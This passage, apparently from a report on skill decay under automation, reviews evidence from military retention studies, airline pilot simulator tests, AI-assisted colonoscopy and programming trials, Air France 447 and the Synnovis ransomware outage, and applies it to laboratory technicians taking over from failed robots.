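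People seem to lose difficult skills quickly when their training was short. It is unclear whether complexity speeds up forgetting after thorough training, and complexity alone is a poor basis for deciding which skills to refresh. The evidence also doesn't justify assuming that people retain complex skills without refreshers. Arthur, Day and colleagues (2007) point out in *Decay, Transfer, and the Reacquisition of a Complex Skill* that earlier research mostly used fairly simple tasks and fairly short breaks. In their own experiment, 192 people trained for about 17 hours on a simulation of naval command, and the break was only eight weeks.

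### How well people learned, and who they are

Overlearning, or continuing to practise a task after one can already do it correctly, is apparently the most important single influence on retention, according to Arthur and colleagues. Several older experiments that Gawron reviews support this. In the instrument flying study, the group with ten training trials always outperformed the group with five. In Youngling and colleagues' 1968 study of simulated space missions, people who had 60 practice trials lost twice as much as people who had 120. Gardlin and Sitterley's 1972 review of the field concluded that the main predictor of retention after any given interval was how well people performed at the end of training.

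The advantage may not last, though. Gawron also describes an experiment by Ammons and colleagues (1958) that compared one hour of practice at a tracking task with eight hours. After two years, the groups no longer differed. In the Army's cannon experiment, the advantage faded much sooner. On each task, some soldiers stopped after one error-free performance, while others completed two more. Two months later, 96% of those with the extra practice could reassemble a machine gun, compared with 74% of the others, and 68% could set the cannon to a given angle, compared with 46%. By the later tests, these differences had mostly disappeared. Rose and colleagues concluded that extra training had no systematic effect over the whole study.

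Two extra repetitions add little training, and many of the soldiers practised the tasks between tests, which would have helped the less trained group catch up. Still, a laboratory should not expect a few extra correct runs at the end of a course to preserve a skill for a year.

People who have trained more need more practice after a break to return to their own best level. In the instrument flying study, the group with ten training trials needed more of this practice than the group with five, though not more in proportion to its original training. The extra training was still useful, because the ten-trial group performed better immediately after the break.

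Long professional experience seems to help people retain a skill when it involves the skill itself. In Der's study of urologists, the trainees' accuracy dropped more than the experts'. General expertise in the same field protects less. Howells and colleagues (2009) had six consultant orthopaedic surgeons who specialised in operating on legs practise a shoulder repair on a bench model. The surgeons improved with repetition, but six months later they had lost the improvement.

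The evidence on ability is mixed. People with higher ability generally retain more, but this may be because they learn more in the same amount of training. Hall and colleagues (1983) controlled for this by having Navy sailors study basic electronics at their own pace until all of them had met the same standard. The higher-ability sailors still remembered significantly more 18 to 34 days later. In the Army experiments, however, scores on the military aptitude test had no consistent relation to how many soldiers passed each task, although two months after training, cannon crew members with higher scores were significantly faster on six of the 14 timed tasks.

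In the naval command simulation, some personal characteristics, such as confidence in one's own ability, were consistently related to skill retention, but all of them together predicted it only weakly. A manager therefore can't reliably guess which of two competent technicians will have kept a skill.

### The Army's method for predicting loss

The Army ran these experiments because units did not have time to refresh every soldier on every task, and it wanted to know which tasks soldiers would forget first, without testing them all. The experiments led to the User's Decision Aid, a set of ten questions about a task. Someone who knows the task well answers them and adds up the points. A low total means people will forget the task quickly.

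*User's Manual for Predicting Military Task Retention* (Rose, Radtke and colleagues, 1985) gives the questions, the points and a definition for every answer. The table below applies them to two bench tasks. One is a routine dilution series, in which a technician dilutes a sample in equal stages by moving a fixed volume from tube to tube. The other is restarting a chromatography instrument after high pressure has stopped it. The instrument separates the components of a liquid by pumping it through a packed column. The answers are illustrative, not measured, and assume that the technician has a clear written procedure for the dilution but only the manufacturer's general manual for the instrument.

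| Question | Possible points | Dilution series | Restart after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task come with a job aid or memory aid? | 0, 1 | Yes: 1 | Yes: 1 |
| How good is the aid? | 1, 2, 25, 56 | Very good: 25 | Marginally good: 2 |
| How many steps are there? | 0, 12, 14, 25 | Six to ten: 12 | More than ten: 0 |
| Must the steps follow a set order? | 0, 5, 10 | All of them: 5 | Some of them: 0 |
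| Does the task itself show whether a step is right? | 0, 11, 19, 22 | For most steps: 19 | For a few steps: 11 |
| Is there a time limit? | 0, 35, 40 | None: 40 | Yes, fairly easy to meet: 35 |
| How demanding is the thinking? | 0, 3, 28, 37 | Simple: 28 | Very complex: 0 |
| How many facts must a person memorize? | 0, 13, 18, 20 | One to three: 18 | Four to eight: 13 |
| How hard are the facts to remember? | 0, 12, 31, 34 | Not hard: 31 | Somewhat hard: 12 |
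| How much fine motor skill does it take? | Up to 16 | Considerable: 16 | None: 2 |
| **Total** | | **195** | **76** |

To turn a total into a prediction, the user finds the nearest score in a printed table and reads across to the weeks or months since people last did the task correctly. The entry is the percentage of a unit that should still be able to do it. In the manual's example, a task that scores 140 has an entry of 36% at 16 weeks. The predicted share of technicians at 16 weeks is higher than 36% for the dilution series, which scores well above 140, and lower for the restart, which scores far below it.

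A laboratory largely controls the answers to two of the questions. If someone writes an illustrated restart guide so clear and complete that a technician needs no other information, the aid's quality earns 56 points instead of 2. The scorer then skips the questions about steps, order and built-in checks, and the facts no longer need memorizing. The total rises from 76 to 148, even if the thinking remains as hard. Such a guide may be impossible to write for an unfamiliar fault, and Rose and colleagues warn that job aids help less with higher thinking than with remembering steps. Time pressure can lower the score. If the diluted samples spoil so quickly that technicians often fail to finish in time, the dilution series drops from 195 to 155.

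The scoring has some odd features. Someone who rates a guide "excellent" skips three questions that can earn points, so a simple task can score higher with a very good guide than with an excellent one. "Considerable" motor skill earns 16 points, while no motor skill earns 2 and "very great" motor skill earns 3. Rose and colleagues chose these weights and revised them to fit their results, rather than deriving them from a theory of memory.

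The reported accuracy is impressive. Different people who rated the same tasks agreed closely, with a correlation of about 0.9, and the correlation between the aid's predictions and the soldiers' actual performance was also around 0.9. There are several reasons for caution:

- The team repeatedly redefined the questions and changed the weights while comparing the ratings with retention data. Such fitting tends to make a method look better on its own data than it would on new tasks. The cannon tasks gave the team new data to test it on, but the development of the aid continued during that year.
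- A high correlation means that the aid ranks tasks well. It does not guarantee that the predicted percentages are right.
- Between 45% and 70% of the cannon crew members reported individual training on the tasks between one test and the next, so the results do not come from pure disuse. Soldiers passed more tasks at six months than at four. The infantry's six-month scores rose so much that the team did not analyse them in detail.
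- The tests extended to about six months, but the aid makes predictions for up to a year.

Savick later applied the aid to a new rocket launcher in *Personnel and Training Evaluation for the M270A1 Fire Control System* (2002), because some crew members would not operate the launcher until months or years after their training. Five experienced trainers and users helped supply the ratings. A laboratory could rate its own procedures this way in an afternoon and get a reasonable first ranking. It should not rely on the aid's percentages until it has tested a few people on a few of the tasks.

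### Skills at the bench

These studies used firing commands, flight simulators and surgical exercises, which share features with pipetting, reading slides under a microscope and keeping cultures free of contamination. Because the skills are not the same, the evidence can only support guesses about laboratory work.

Surgical exercises come closest, since they also require small, precise hand movements, often under magnification. In a study by Schildt and colleagues, microsurgery students kept more than half of their gains after a year. The other surgical results are mixed and come from small groups. In a study led by Hiemstra (2009), eight medical students practised five exercises once a week for five weeks, and a year later they were significantly worse at only one. In a study led by Maagaard (2011), beginners who learned to remove a fallopian tube on a simulator still had the skill after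 six months but had lost all of it after 18. The experienced surgeons in that study performed consistently, but they had kept operating every day, so the study did not test what happens when experts stop.

On this evidence, pipetting should last fairly well, at least among people who did it for years, because it is a physical skill that they repeated hundreds of times a day. Parts of the technique could still deteriorate unnoticed. For example, a technician who has begun to draw up slightly too little liquid cannot see the error in the tube.

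Aseptic technique, which means handling materials without letting microbes into them, looks more vulnerable. It consists largely of rules that the equipment does not prompt people to follow, such as never passing a hand over an open dish. Someone who breaks a rule finds out only days later, if a culture turns cloudy, and may never learn which movement caused it. The cannon crews dropped steps under the same conditions. A technician could therefore work quickly and confidently after a long break while contaminating samples.

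Reading slides is mostly recognizing and naming things, which is roughly what the infantrymen had to do with vehicles. But they had learned the vehicles in a short course, and a microscopist with ten years' experience knows far more about cells than they knew about vehicles. The infantry result applies better to a recruit who learned to classify cells in a few days and then left the work to image-analysis software.

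## What supervising automation does to skill

Most experiments on forgetting test people who have stopped practising altogether. Technicians who supervise a robot still practise part of the job, because they load plates, read screens and occasionally free a stuck gripper. How much they practise depends on what they do while the machine runs.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes two ways for airline pilots to stay in practice. Many airlines let them switch off the automation occasionally and fly by hand. Standard procedure also requires them to check the automation's work, for example by making a rough calculation when the flight computer picks a new point to begin the descent. Together, these rehearse many of the skills that the automation has taken over. A pilot who programs the route and then thinks about something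 else logs just as many hours but rehearses only the programming.

People who have supervised a machine for a year may be as confident in their skills as before, whereas after a year's leave both they and their colleagues would know they were out of practice. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) describes a 2008 study by Gillen in which pilots rated their manual flying higher than their performance in a simulator justified. They flew below the certification standard, so they would have failed an official test.

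### Four problems that are easy to confuse

If the robot stops and the technicians who take over ruin a plate of samples, there are at least four possible explanations. People often call all of them "deskilling".

| Problem | What it means at the bench | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | The technicians could once prepare the plate by hand but no longer can | Test the same people without the machine, before and after they come to rely on it |
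| Never-skilling | They learned the job with the robot already running, and never could do it by hand | Teach one group with the machine and another without it, then test both without it |
| Overtrust | They could prepare the plate, but they believe the robot's record when it is wrong | Plant an error in the machine's output and see who acts on it |
| Loss of the current picture | They could prepare the plate and would question the record, but they don't know which wells the robot has filled | Stop the process without warning and ask what state it is in |

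Each problem needs a different remedy. Pipetting practice won't help technicians who have lost track of the samples. They may need only a good log and twenty minutes to read it. The problems can also cause one another. For example, people who never learned to do a task by hand have less basis for doubting how the machine does it.

Some researchers in medical education also describe mis-skilling, which *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) defines as acquiring a flawed skill that looks like real competence. It is particularly hard to detect because the person performs the task fluently.

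### Sixteen airline pilots in a simulator

Casner and colleagues recruited seven captains and nine first officers who flew Boeing 747-400s for US carriers. They had an average of 17,844 flight hours, including 623 in the past year. Each spent about five hours on the experiment, in a 747-400 simulator at a NASA research centre. Another pilot, who worked for the researchers, sat beside each participant, carried out any task the participant delegated, and offered no advice.

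To test physical skills, the researchers had the pilots follow a programmed route at three levels of automation. At the highest level, the autopilot and an automatic throttle flew the aircraft. At the middle level, the throttle stayed automatic, but pilots moved the controls by hand and followed a flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. At the lowest level, they flew from the basic instruments, without autopilot or flight director. All 16 pilots said they had practised flying this way thoroughly in their original training, but only two said they still did so at least sometimes to maintain the skill.

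The pilots' control skills were mostly intact. While descending towards the airport, they left their course in none of 48 assignments at the two higher levels of automation and in one of 48 at the lowest. They strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude in 5 of 48 assignments at both hand-flown levels and in 1 of 48 with the autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance.

The pilots had more trouble during the busy few minutes when they had to break off a landing and climb away. At one hand-flown level they missed the assigned speed by more than 10 knots in 12 of 32 cases, compared with 2 of 32 at the other. The results table lists the 12 errors under the lowest level of automation, but the text places them at the middle level, so it is unclear whether the flight director helped.

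To test cognitive skills, the researchers took away the flight management computer, which stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and shows it on a map. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacons instead, resetting the equipment as they passed each point on the route. They had all trained thoroughly in this but no longer practised it.

| Navigation task | Errors |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
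| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Keep to the assigned speed | 0 of 32 |
| Keep to the assigned altitude | 5 of 32 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for breaking off the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after breaking off | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot made none of these errors. Nearly all still remembered how to operate the beacon equipment, but they went wrong because they didn't go back to the chart, work out where they were, and decide what to do next. Four pilots read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud, and then failed to descend to it.

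This resembles losing the current picture, but the pilots had flown the whole route themselves rather than taking over an unfamiliar situation halfway through. They had become worse at keeping the picture up to date. A technician with the same problem would pipette accurately by hand but lose track of which plates had received their second reagent.

The researchers also switched off the system that warns of instrument failures, without telling the pilots, and then introduced three failures. First the pilot's own altimeter gave wrong readings, and then the pilot's heading indicator did, while the cockpit's other altimeters and heading indicators still worked. Finally, a blockage made every airspeed reading wrong.

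Nearly every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but many did not investigate. Five never checked the other altimeters, and all five left their assigned altitude by more than 300 feet. Seven of the 11 who did check also left it. When the airspeed readings failed, all but one pilot followed the false readings until the stall warning shook the control column. Fourteen then lowered the nose, as they should, but only five also added power. Half of the pilots triggered the warning no more than twice, and the other half between 4 and 13 times.

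Seven pilots had said that they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training, but they did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that this may be because the training covers only a few familiar failures.

Roughly every two minutes, except during the failures, a researcher asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the immediate task, the flight more generally, or something else. Off-task thoughts made up 20% of answers with the autopilot on, 12% at the middle level and 7% at the lowest. They were not significantly related to errors in handling the aircraft, but pilots who had more of them made more errors in the navigation test (r = 0.56). Pilots who had more off-task thoughts over the whole session also triggered more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (r = 0.76).

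Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who let their minds wander while the automation flies lose the habit of following the flight, and eventually the skill. The correlations are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that some people are more distractible and therefore make more errors on any given day. Because the study had 16 pilots, the true correlation behind the 0.56 could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8 by the usual calculation.

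The researchers tested these pilots once and had no comparison group who had flown without automation, so they measured how well the pilots could work unaided, not how much skill they had lost. Because all 16 had learned beacon navigation thoroughly, deskilling is a reasonable explanation and never-skilling an unlikely one. The failure test is harder to interpret, since a pilot who keeps following an altimeter after questioning it may lack diagnostic skill or trust the instrument too much. Casner and colleagues also warn that the good results for control skills depend on pilots mastering those skills at the start, and may not hold if future training puts less emphasis on flying by hand.

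### Studies that found worn control skills

Haslbeck and colleagues found clearer evidence of skill loss. They compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers from a large European airline. The captains had more than four times the flight hours, but had personally made an average of 3.4 landings in the past 30 days, compared with 16.6 for the first officers. Since confident pilots are more likely to volunteer for such a test, the researchers chose pilots at random, and the airline put the session on their work schedules.

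Each pilot flew a simulated approach to Munich in the middle of the night, timed to feel like the end of a long flight. Partway through, the researchers disabled the autopilot and flight director, so the pilot had to land by hand, following the radio beams that guide aircraft to the runway. Seven of the 27 captains and two of the 30 first officers deviated by more than one dot on the cockpit display, the limit under licensing standards. Chance could explain that difference because the counts are small, but the captains' average deviations were also more than twice as large as the first officers', which is very unlikely to be chance.

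The captains differed from the first officers in other ways. They were 20 years older on average, and they flew a simulator of a much heavier aircraft. Their two most recent training sessions had concentrated on decision-making, while the first officers' sessions had included manual flying. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from long-haul flying with the autopilot on.

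Ebbatson had avoided part of this difficulty in 2009 by relating pilots' manual performance to their flying records. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, the results showed that flying in the few weeks before the test mattered more than total career flying hours. Ebbatson, Harris and two colleagues examined the same relationship in a 2010 paper. Casner and colleagues cite that paper as evidence of "rustiness", meaning that pilots had become less precise but made few errors that would matter in operation, and consider their own results similar.

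The studies seem to disagree mostly because they measured different things. Casner and colleagues counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, which misses a gradual loss of precision. Haslbeck and colleagues recorded deviations continuously and applied a stricter limit, yet three quarters of their captains stayed within it. In Casner's experiment, two of the 16 pilots drifted completely off the descent path when they flew without a flight director, though they noticed quickly and broke off the landing. Casner's pilots were volunteers, and 11 of them said they flew with the autopilot off at least sometimes, so they may have been in better practice than most.

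The most likely interpretation of both studies is that control skills fade slowly and unevenly. Most experienced people stay within acceptable limits, but a minority do not, and recent practice is strongly related to who stays within them. Average performance can therefore be acceptable even when some people have fallen below the standard, which matters when a laboratory depends on two people on the night shift.

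### Doctors who use AI to find polyps

The best-known evidence on deskilling through AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the lining of the bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer. AI detection systems draw a box around anything suspicious in the video. Doctors are usually judged by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports a randomized trial in which an AI system raised this rate from 40.4% to 54.8%.

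In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors who have got used to AI perform without it. They compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors at several centres did without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). If each procedure is treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the fall is about 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points. A commentary in the same journal described this as the first clinical evidence from everyday practice consistent with deskilling through AI.

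A critic named Ahmad objected in the same journal, and Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, summarize the objections:

- The patients before and after differed in characteristics that affect how many adenomas there are to find.
- Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera. Doctors who look for less time tend to find less. If they had started to hurry, their effort would have changed, and they might be able to reverse that at once.
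- There were only 19 doctors, so a few of them could have had a large influence on the result.
- The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

The first two objections are serious, because either could explain the whole fall without any deskilling. The last is weaker, at least for advanced growths, because these are rarer than ordinary adenomas and a study of this size could easily miss a real decline.

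*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors at three clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, since this measure doesn't require laboratory analysis of the tissue.

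| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI system helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's performance differed significantly between the first and last phases, after adjustment for differences between patients where needed. Six doctors did worse at the end than at the beginning, five did better, and two stayed about the same. Pedersen and colleagues concluded that using the system had neither improved nor eroded the doctors' unaided skill.

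The trial does not refute the earlier study. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio between the first and last phases runs from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from about 28% to 23%, close to the fall that Budzyń and colleagues reported. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. Some of them may have paid it little attention, in which case they would have had little reliance on it to recover from. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few procedures in the last phase, one of them only 14.

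The studies also differed in timing. Budzyń's doctors were using AI for some patients while the researchers measured their work on others. Pedersen's doctors had stopped using it altogether, and most did dozens or hundreds of colonoscopies in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, their trial would be poorly suited to detecting it, because an average over that many procedures would hide a decline that lasted only for the first few.

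Pedersen and colleagues point to one possible mechanism. In a study led by Troya, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when the AI system was on. Someone who gets used to waiting for the box might search less actively when it doesn't appear. This would be a change in habit rather than a loss of the ability to recognize an adenoma, and might be quicker to correct.

A third study, led by Okumura and covering three years, also found no decline in detection rates in procedures without AI after its introduction, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. But doctors may have improved for other reasons over that time, which could conceal some deskilling. On the current evidence, AI-related deskilling in colonoscopy is plausible but unproven, and any effect seems unlikely to be both large and lasting.

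### Learning with the machine already there

The doctors in these studies already knew how to do colonoscopies, but Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested never-skilling in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. Tamkin works at the AI company Anthropic, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there. They paid 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library for the programming language Python that lets a program do several things at once. All used Python regularly, but none had used Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

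The programmers with the AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to InfoQ (2026), a software news site. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, which could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers who worked without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. People also need to be able to find errors to supervise code written by AI.

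Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the programmers with the assistant by how they used it:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Started with a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
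| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The programmers who asked only about concepts did about as well as those who worked without AI. But the groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more capable to begin with, so the table can't show that doing the same would have helped the others.

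More than half of the participants had written code for at least seven years, and at every level of experience those without AI scored higher on average. Never-skilling therefore affects experienced people as well as beginners. An experienced technician who first uses a new instrument through the robot's software may never learn to run it directly.

The experiment measured learning but not how long it lasted, because the quiz came straight after the tasks. Shen and Tamkin told participants to work as fast as they could, which may have encouraged them to hand over more of the work. The assistant answered questions in a chat window, while many current systems write and test whole programs themselves. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from those systems, because users no longer have to think about what to ask, but they did not test this.

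In the first of their early trials, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second about 25% did so despite a stricter warning. They solved the problem by moving to a different recruitment platform and recording participants' screens. A laboratory that tells staff to do some work by hand may need to check that they do.

Other trials have had different results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a test without AI after some of them had learned with an assistant. Those who had learned with it scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the advantage remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among people who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text lost their gains when they worked without it. In another set of trials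 with 1,222 participants, AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. These comparisons between types of use have the same weakness as Shen and Tamkin's, because people chose how to use the assistant.

Research on calculators gives some reason for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' calculation and problem-solving skills. They hypothesize that AI might be different because it composes whole answers, while a calculator only does the arithmetic. A liquid handler may be more like a calculator, since it carries out a step that the technician has already planned, whereas an AI system that chooses the experiments also takes over the planning.

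### Trust and confidence

None of the colonoscopy or programming studies was designed to measure overtrust. To do that, researchers must give people wrong advice and see whether they follow it. Sánchez reviews an experiment in which readers of breast X-rays became much less accurate when the AI system's suggestions were wrong. In another trial, doctors trained in how AI works were still misled by its errors. Someone can fail such a test without having lost any skill, because they might have read the same image correctly without the AI's suggestion.

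People may find it hard to notice their own overtrust. Tsim and colleagues cite research showing that as people rely on AI more, they become worse at catching its errors but no less confident. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, gave students and staff at a German university four mathematical problems. On the hardest, 48% of answers were right, but participants' belief that they were right was about 35 percentage points higher. Only 23 people took part in that round, nearly all of them used ChatGPT every day, and there was no comparison group, so the study can't show that AI caused the overconfidence.

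People also overestimate themselves without AI. Tsim and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Cleary and others in which 157 first-year medical students questioned and examined simulated patients, and 95% to 98% of them overrated their own performance. Technicians who are sure they could still do the robot's work may therefore have overestimated their skill even before the robot arrived.

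## What people need in order to take over when automation fails

When a robot stops partway through a plate, people first have to notice the failure, find out what went wrong, make the process safe, and work out what the robot had and had not done. Then they have to do the remaining work by hand and return the process to the machine. A takeover can fail at any of these six steps, so technicians who could pipette every sample correctly may still lose them all.

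| Step | Skill | Information and equipment | Staffing | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | Knowing what normal running looks like | An alarm or reading that doesn't depend on the failed part | Someone close enough to hear or see it | Nobody notices, or so many alarms sound that people miss the important one |
| Diagnose it | Understanding the process and comparing independent readings | A second instrument and a record of recent events | One person to investigate while another watches the process | People settle on the wrong cause, or their attempted repair adds a second fault |
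| Make the process safe | A few well-practised actions | A stop control that works without the software, and a cold place for samples | Enough people to reach everything in time | People use up the time on diagnosis |
| Reconstruct its state | Reading logs and checking them against the samples | A record that survives the failure, and labels that people can read | Ideally someone who was there before the failure | The record stops too early or is wrong |
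| Do the work by hand | The manual method and keeping track of the steps | Pipettes, a paper procedure, instruments with their own controls | Usually more people than the machine needed | The work is too slow, or tired people make mistakes |
| Hand back | Checking that the machine's results are right | Back-ups, test samples and a record of the manual work | People to repair the machine while others keep working | The machine restarts with the fault still there, or with an outdated record |

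The order of the steps can change. If a process is dangerous, people should make it safe before they diagnose the fault. If the samples can be stored in a freezer, diagnosis can wait for an engineer in the morning, as long as someone checks that the fault did not affect the plates the robot had already finished.

People also need different kinds of competence for different steps. In *Cognitive Readiness*, a talk on control room training, Kluge (2016) distinguishes rare situations that standard procedures cover, such as starting up a plant, from abnormal ones that are ambiguous, threatening and urgent. In the rare situations, people have to recall rules they have not used for a long time. No rule fits the abnormal ones, so people have to solve the problem from their knowledge of the process. Preparing a plate by hand resembles the first kind of situation. Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault can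 be the second kind, and rehearsing the manual method does little to prepare people for it. Kluge also warns that people who have the right knowledge may be unable to use it when they are overloaded, under pressure from a supervisor, or having a physical stress reaction.

### How much time people have

Pilots may have only seconds to take over. The safety model for airliners assumes that they react to some warnings within a few seconds, according to the BEA, the French air accident investigator. Operators of process plants more often have minutes, because large tanks take time to fill or heat up, though some chemical reactions leave them much less time.

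The time people have to take over in a laboratory varies widely. A runaway reaction, in which the heat from a reaction makes it go faster and release more heat, can become dangerous within seconds. Half-treated samples may last for minutes or an hour, and cells that need feeding may last for some hours. Samples in a working freezer can wait for days or much longer. One laboratory may have all of these at once, so the people on duty need to know which to deal with first.

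Technicians who take over from a failed robot can use only the time left after they get the alarm, reach the bench and work out what the robot has done. Suppose a reagent ruins a plate of 96 samples unless someone adds the next reagent within 40 minutes. The alarm reaches the technicians after 5 minutes, they take 10 to get to the bench, and they need 15 to work out which wells the robot has filled. That leaves 10 minutes. One technician who treats four samples a minute needs 24 minutes for the plate, and two working together need 12. Better pipetting won't save all the samples, but a clearer log might, as would a reagent that tolerates a pause in the refrigerator. When a hazard such as a runaway reaction leaves less time than it takes to reach the bench, an automatic shutdown has to protect people.

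Having plenty of time can also cause problems. Research that Vu and colleagues reviewed found that people took longer to resume control from a machine when they felt no time pressure, and responded more slowly when they were doing several things at once. Staff who know that a broken freezer will stay cold until tomorrow may keep doing other work and start moving the samples too late.

### Air France 447

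On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Searchers found the flight recorders on the seabed 23 months later, and the BEA used them to reconstruct the flight in its 2012 final report.

The captain was resting and two co-pilots were flying when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The computers received inconsistent speed readings, so the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. An aircraft stalls when air meets the wings at too steep an angle and they lose lift.

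| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The co-pilot in the right seat took the controls and pulled the nose up |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot said that they had lost the airspeed readings |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand display showed the correct speed again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning began to sound continuously |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain came back into the cockpit |
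| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recordings stopped |

The pilots noticed the failure at once and named it correctly, but they did not follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The messages on their screen listed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, but none identified the cause. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds, which may be why neither pilot ever mentioned the stall warning. The co-pilot who was not flying then switched his colleague's display to a different source of speed data just before the original source recovered, which prolonged the false reading.

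Making the aircraft safe would have been fairly simple, because the procedure mainly involves setting a suitable nose angle and engine thrust and leaving them there. Instead, the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The speed readings were wrong for only about a minute, but by then the aircraft was already outside the conditions in which it could keep flying.

Parts of the automation kept working and made things worse. The two crossed bars on the display that show pilots which way to steer vanished and reappeared several times, and at one point indicated that the pilot should raise the nose. The procedure requires pilots to switch the bars off, but nobody did. The stall warning was designed to stop when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the data as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the data became valid and the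 warning returned. At least twice he responded by raising the nose again, and the warning stopped.

A half-working laboratory system could mislead people in the same way. If the scheduler crashes and restarts on its own, it may keep giving instructions based on an outdated record. If a sensor stops reporting, its alarm may stop, and staff may think they have solved the problem.

The captain's return shows how hard it is to reconstruct the state of a process quickly. He had missed the start of the failure, and the co-pilots could tell him only that they had lost control and tried everything. The BEA concluded that he would have needed to question them about the sequence of events, but there was no time, and it was probably already too late to recover. An expert called at home by a laboratory faces the same problem. If the people on site have written down what they saw and changed, the expert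 can at least start from their notes.

The crew's roles were also unclear. The captain had left without formally naming who was in charge. He had implicitly chosen the co-pilot who was flying, with 2,936 flight hours, but the other co-pilot had 6,547 and soon took the lead. Neither explained his intentions clearly. Two technicians on a night shift could have the same problem if each assumes that the other is deciding.

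The evidence from the Air France 447 crash fits missing training better than skill decay. Both co-pilots held valid licences, and the more experienced one had flown the outbound leg to regain the recent practice that his licence required. Both had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous six months. But neither had trained for that procedure, or for flying by hand, at high altitude. Their stall exercises were also at low altitude, and they knew that the warning was coming. The BEA noted that other crews had also failed to apply the airspeed procedure and had dismissed stall warnings as false. Casner and colleagues later found a similar problem in the simulator, where most pilots noticed false readings but many did not investigate them. The co-pilots' problem was closer to never having learned a skill than to losing one, so practising more of what they already knew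 might not have helped.

### A pathology service without its computers

On Air France 447, the takeover failed before anyone could settle into working by hand. At Synnovis, a company that tests blood and other samples for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London, the early steps were much easier and the manual work went on for months. On 3 June 2024, criminals attacked the company with ransomware, which locks an organisation's files so that the attackers can demand payment.

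The attack affected almost all of the company's computer systems. According to Synnovis' *Update on Cyber Incident* (2024), the analysers had trouble identifying and processing incoming samples, and results could not be sent out in the usual way. Staff went back to paper for many of these tasks, and capacity fell sharply.

NHS England's *Weekly Data* (2024) tracks the recovery. The table shows how many planned operations and other procedures the two worst-affected hospital trusts had to postpone in some of the weeks.

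| Week in 2024 | Share of normal testing capacity | Procedures postponed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 9 June | About 10% | 814 |
| 10 to 16 June | About 30% | 383 |
| 17 to 23 June | About 45% | 205 |
| 24 to 30 June | About 54% | 136 |
| 8 to 14 July | About 54% | 71 |
| 22 to 28 July | 67% | 52 |
| 5 to 11 August | About 85% | 13 |
| 12 to 18 August | 100% | 3 |

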